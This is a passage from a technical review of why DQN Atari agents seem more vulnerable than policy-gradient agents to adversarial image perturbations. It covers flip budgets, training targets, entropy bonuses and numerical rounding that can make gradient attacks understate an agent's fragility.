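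They didn't test that assumption, which amounts to fixing the gradient norm in the flip budget. In their experiment, PGD at ε = 0.005 could force any chosen action on a Pong agent but could rarely force a chosen label on a classifier, and they didn't include a policy-gradient agent. Policy-gradient training resembles cross-entropy training when an action keeps turning out better than expected, since each update raises that action's output relative to the others. But the advantage shrinks as the agent's reward estimates rise to match the actual rewards, and an entropy bonus discourages large gaps between outputs.

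Small gaps between the actions' Q-values could still make DQN fragile if the gradients of those gaps don't shrink along with them. In Pong, the Q-values of all the actions rise and fall together, depending mostly on who is about to score. The network has to represent this large common part as well as the small differences between actions. If the common part doesn't cancel exactly when one Q-value is subtracted from another, the remainder adds to the gap's gradient without necessarily widening the gap.

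Comparing dueling agents with standard DQN agents could test this conjecture. A dueling network computes the common part separately and adds it equally to every action, so the common part cancels exactly in the margin. If dueling agents had larger flip budgets than standard DQN agents with equal clean returns, imperfect cancellation would be a likely cause of the fragility.

Unlike a policy's margin, the Q-value margin is also the future reward that the agent expects to lose by taking the rival action once and playing well afterwards. A decision with a tiny margin may flip easily, but the agent expects to lose little reward from that mistake. Under a constant attack the agent doesn't play well afterwards, so small losses can still add up. A comparison of flip budgets should therefore give most weight to frames where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, such as those that Lin et al. looked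 for with their timing rule.

### Learning from moving targets

DQN's training targets depend on its own estimates, so they change as it learns. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes networks generalize too little between similar situations.

Their argument starts with an agent that stores its value estimates in a table. They split the errors in the table into patterns, each with a number λ between −1 and 1. A pattern with λ near 1 hardly changes from one moment of the game to the next, while a pattern with λ near −1 switches sign at every step. After training time t, each pattern has shrunk by a factor of

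exp(−t(1 − γλ))

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the exponent grows at a rate of 0.01 for the smoothest pattern and 1.99 for the most jagged, so the agent learns the jagged one about 200 times as fast. If it learned from complete returns instead, it would learn all the patterns at the same rate. Lyle and colleagues argue that a neural network that has to fit jagged patterns early in training ends up behaving more like a lookup table.

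To measure generalisation, researchers updated a network on one screen and recorded how its predictions changed on others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, updating a DQN agent on one screen changed its predictions on other screens less after training than before. In ProcGen games, a network trained only to estimate future reward generalised less than the policy networks, at least early in training.

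"Smooth" here means smooth across successive moments of play, not across similar images. But successive Atari screens usually look alike, so a network that gives them very different values must be sensitive to small visual differences, which would tend to increase the gradient norm and shrink the flip budget.

Lyle and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of DQN's training method. They trained new networks on stored play from trained DQN agents in four Atari games. Some networks learned to copy the agent's Q-values for every action, and others learned to predict which action the agent would choose. They then added Gaussian noise to the images and checked whether each network still chose the same action.

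Both fresh networks changed their choices less often than the original agent. The action predictor was the most stable, and it matched or nearly matched the original's score in three of the four games. The network that copied Q-values had the same kind of output as the original but learned from fixed targets, so its improvement suggests that moving targets make the original less stable. The action predictor improved further, which suggests that learning actions instead of values also helps, although the small entropy bonus in its training may have contributed.

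Running PGD against all three networks at the same budgets would show whether the improvement under noise also holds under adversarial perturbations. This would require no new reinforcement learning.

The result also makes replayed data a less likely cause. DQN learns from stored play, while A3C, TRPO and PPO learn from fresh play. But both of the new networks also learned from replayed data, and they tolerated noise better than the agent that had produced the data. Replay could even make agents more robust, since the memory holds a wide range of screens. The A3C paper introduced a form of Q-learning that uses parallel play instead of a replay memory. If agents trained that way were as sturdy under attack as A3C, replay would be a likely cause, but if they were as fragile as DQN, it wouldn't be the cause.

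A3C also has moving targets. In the four-game study, its policy and its estimate of future reward shared every layer except the last, so training the estimate also shaped the features the policy used. In several ProcGen games, Lyle and colleagues found that, early in training, policy updates generalised more when the policy and the reward estimate had separate networks. If moving targets cause fragility, A3C agents with separate networks should be more robust than those with shared layers.

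### Sampling an action or taking the top one

DQN agents take their top action, while A3C and TRPO agents sample. This could be a reason for DQN's fragility, though Huang and colleagues note the difference without proposing it as one. Suppose an attack lowers the right action's probability to 0.4 and raises a wrong action's to 0.6. An agent that samples still plays the right action 40% of the time, while an agent that takes the top action never does.

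The invented policy-gradient agent from earlier, with a margin m of 3 and a gradient norm of 500, illustrates the size of the effect. If it has only two actions, it chooses the right one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

| ε | Margin | Right action if the agent samples | Right action if it takes the top one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 1.5 | 82% | 100% |
| 0.0068 | −0.4 | 40% | 0% |
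| 0.012 | −3.0 | 5% | 0% |

Sampling leads to more mistakes below the flip budget of 0.006 and fewer above it. By twice the flip budget, it hardly helps.

Action sampling can't explain the largest gap between DQN and A3C. The A3C agents that withstood perturbations of one grey level in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues always took their most probable action. Sun and colleagues later attacked defended DQN and A3C agents from the same team, and again both kinds took their top-ranked action. At three grey levels, the PA-AD attack ruined the DQN agent's play in RoadRunner but lowered the A3C agent's score only from 30,854 to 29,768. In BankHeist, DQN fell from 1,060 to 397 and A3C from 847 to 620. The defence may have suited the A3C agents better.

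In other studies, A3C and A2C agents did sample their actions, and sampling may account for some of their advantage. An experimenter could measure how much by running the same attack twice on a single trained agent, letting it sample in one set of episodes and take its most probable action in the other.

### Entropy bonuses

A3C's training objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. Its weight was 0.01 in the four-game study. The bonus discourages large margins, which by itself would make actions easier to flip. It would make an agent more robust only if it reduced the gradient norm by a larger factor than the margin.

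The best evidence that an entropy bonus might affect robustness comes from outside Atari. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, using five entropy levels with ten agents at each. The bonus fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so all the agents had the same objective after that. The agents were trained on clean observations and tested with Gaussian noise.

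In both systems, some entropy bonus reduced the harm from noise. Raising the bonus beyond a certain level kept helping in one system but made the agents less robust in the other. The size of the network's weights broadly followed the same pattern. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured weight size by multiplying the layers' norms, which gives an upper limit on how sharply the outputs can change with the input. Smaller weights could therefore mean a smaller gradient and a larger flip budget.

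Theoretical results on entropy mostly concern threats other than image attacks. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes proofs that regularising a policy protects it against changes to the rewards or to the way the environment responds, neither of which an image attack alters. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that entropy-trained agents keep their distance from situations that would end in failure. This makes their most likely actions robust to action noise, where the environment sometimes carries out a different action from the one chosen. An Atari agent with this habit might lose fewer points for each wrong action, even if the attacker could change its actions just as easily.

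The standard TRPO objective has no entropy bonus, so unless the TRPO code added one, a bonus also can't explain why TRPO did better than DQN in three games. To settle the question for A3C, someone could repeat the five-level experiment on Atari, with ten agents per level, and attack the agents with PGD while they take their most probable actions. Measuring margins and gradient norms would also show whether the bonus changes the ratio between them.

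### Limits on policy updates

The limits that TRPO and PPO place on policy updates don't apply to changes in the image, but they could still protect an agent if limiting the updates led to networks with smaller gradients.

The available evidence doesn't favour this idea. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, A2C, which has no such limit, tended to withstand constant FGSM better than PPO. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) reports a similar order for agents balancing a pole in CartPole. With at most five perturbations per episode, an attacker reduced the DQN agent's reward by 462.5 points, the PPO agent's by 268.2 and the A2C agent's by 224. With so few perturbations, the test mainly measures how much damage a few mistakes do, so it doesn't show which agent's actions are easiest to flip.

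PPO and A2C also differ in other ways. For example, PPO reuses each batch of play for several rounds of training, which could itself affect robustness. A more controlled test would be to train PPO agents with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and with no limit, keeping everything else the same. If robustness didn't change with the limit among agents with similar clean returns, the limit wouldn't explain their robustness.

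### Networks, frames and variants of DQN

The four-game study used one network design for all its agents, so network differences can't explain its ranking. Such differences could explain much of the gap that Oikarinen and colleagues found, since only their A3C agents had max-pooling.

The DQN agents in that comparison also differed from plain DQN. Zhang and colleagues trained them with Double DQN, which changes how the agent computes its targets, and prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences that the agent predicted badly. Either change could affect the margins or the gradients.

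The number of frames an agent sees also affects how easily an attack can change its action. With the same margin and the same average gradient per input, changing the action of a one-frame agent takes four times as large a perturbation per pixel as changing that of a four-frame agent. Comparisons between studies often mix one-frame and four-frame agents.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks' small size is another cause. The usual DQN network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, while image classifiers can have a hundred layers or more. They cite work by Mądry and colleagues indicating that larger networks can be more robust even when trained only on clean images. Network size might explain why Atari agents are more fragile than image classifiers, but not why DQN is more fragile than A3C when both use the same network.

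An experimenter could separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network by training DQN and A3C on both designs, with and without pooling, for the same number of steps. If A3C's advantage disappeared whenever both used the same network, the largest reported gap would have little to do with the training algorithm.

### How an attack can fail on a fragile agent

All these explanations assume that policy-gradient agents really are sturdier. Some of them may only be harder to attack with the usual loss. The gradient of that loss can be rearranged into one part for the rivals and one for the preferred action:

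∇J = Σ p(b)∇z(b) − (1 − p(a*))∇z(a*)

with the sum running over the rivals b. When the agent is almost certain of its choice, 1 − p(a*) is tiny, and a computer may round it to zero.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows when this happens. Standard software computes p(a*) as 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the gap between the top output and the combined outputs of the rival actions. With two actions, m is the action margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^(−m) to 1 has no effect once m exceeds about 16.6, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the preferred action's term becomes zero. The rival actions' terms remain nonzero until m reaches about 88, because the computer can store very small numbers accurately if it doesn't add them to 1.

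For outputs of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the gap is about 17.3. Barron and colleagues found that standard software rounded both the loss and the top output's gradient to zero in this case. Their rearranged formula avoids the rounding. They were studying problems in training, but an attacker uses the same calculation.

FGSM still produces a full-sized perturbation, but it may move many pixels the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the preferred action's output at a rate of 0.5 and the rival action's at a rate of 0.2. Brightening the pixel widens the margin between them, so the attacker should darken it. If the preferred action's term is missing, only the rival action's +0.2 remains, and FGSM brightens the pixel.

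If the gap is large enough, the other actions' terms also round to zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) puts this limit at about 103 for 32-bit numbers, higher than the 88 given by Barron and colleagues because it includes a range of very small numbers that some software discards. When the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the agent gets its clean return at any perturbation budget.

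This failure would make policy-gradient agents look more robust than DQN agents. In Pong, where each point is worth 1, Q-values for different actions rarely differ by more than a point or two, far below 17. A policy's outputs have no such limit, although an entropy bonus discourages extreme certainty. If we multiply the outputs of the invented policy-gradient agent by 10, its margin becomes 30 and its gradient norm 5,000. Its top action still flips at 0.006, but the preferred action's term drops out of the usual loss. The attack studies don't report output gaps, so we don't know whether any of their agents had gaps this large.

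Rounding does cause misleading results with image classifiers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify it as one reason PGD with cross-entropy overstates robustness. They divide all the outputs by the gap between the top two and multiply by a chosen constant before computing the loss. This leaves the classifier's decision unchanged but brings the probabilities back into a range the computer can handle. On three standard image datasets, their attack was stronger than attacks using ordinary cross-entropy.

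A margin loss avoids the problem more simply. The attacker maximises

J = z(b) − z(a*)

where b is the strongest rival. This loss has no probabilities that could round to 1, and its gradient points directly towards the flip. Yu and colleagues note that losses of this kind ignore some of the outputs, which can weaken them, so it makes sense to try rescaled outputs as well.

PGD with ordinary cross-entropy can also reveal the failure, but less reliably. If its first steps bring the gap below 17, the missing term returns to the gradient and later steps go in the right direction. If the gradient is exactly zero at the start, PGD never moves unless it begins from a random point where the gradient isn't zero. The clearest sign of false robustness would be that an agent keeps its score under PGD with cross-entropy but loses it under PGD with a margin loss at the same budget. Oikarinen and colleagues'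 A3C Pong agent, which kept a perfect score at three grey levels, would be a good one to test.

Taking more steps doesn't always make an attack stronger. Qiaoben and colleagues found PGD generally stronger than FGSM in Atari games, but in *RoAd-RL* PGD did less damage than FGSM to the DQN agent landing a spacecraft. That PGD attack took ten steps of a tenth of ε each, so unlike FGSM it could end up changing the input by less than the full ε allowed.

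An attack can also target the wrong output. For DQN agents, Tekgul and colleagues computed their universal patterns from the Q-values that choose the action. For A2C and PPO agents, they copied the part of the network that estimates future reward, which doesn't choose the action. The PPO agent in Freeway may have resisted some fixed patterns partly for this reason, although the A2C agent collapsed under the same procedure. Computing the patterns again from the PPO agent's action probabilities would show how much of its resistance remains.
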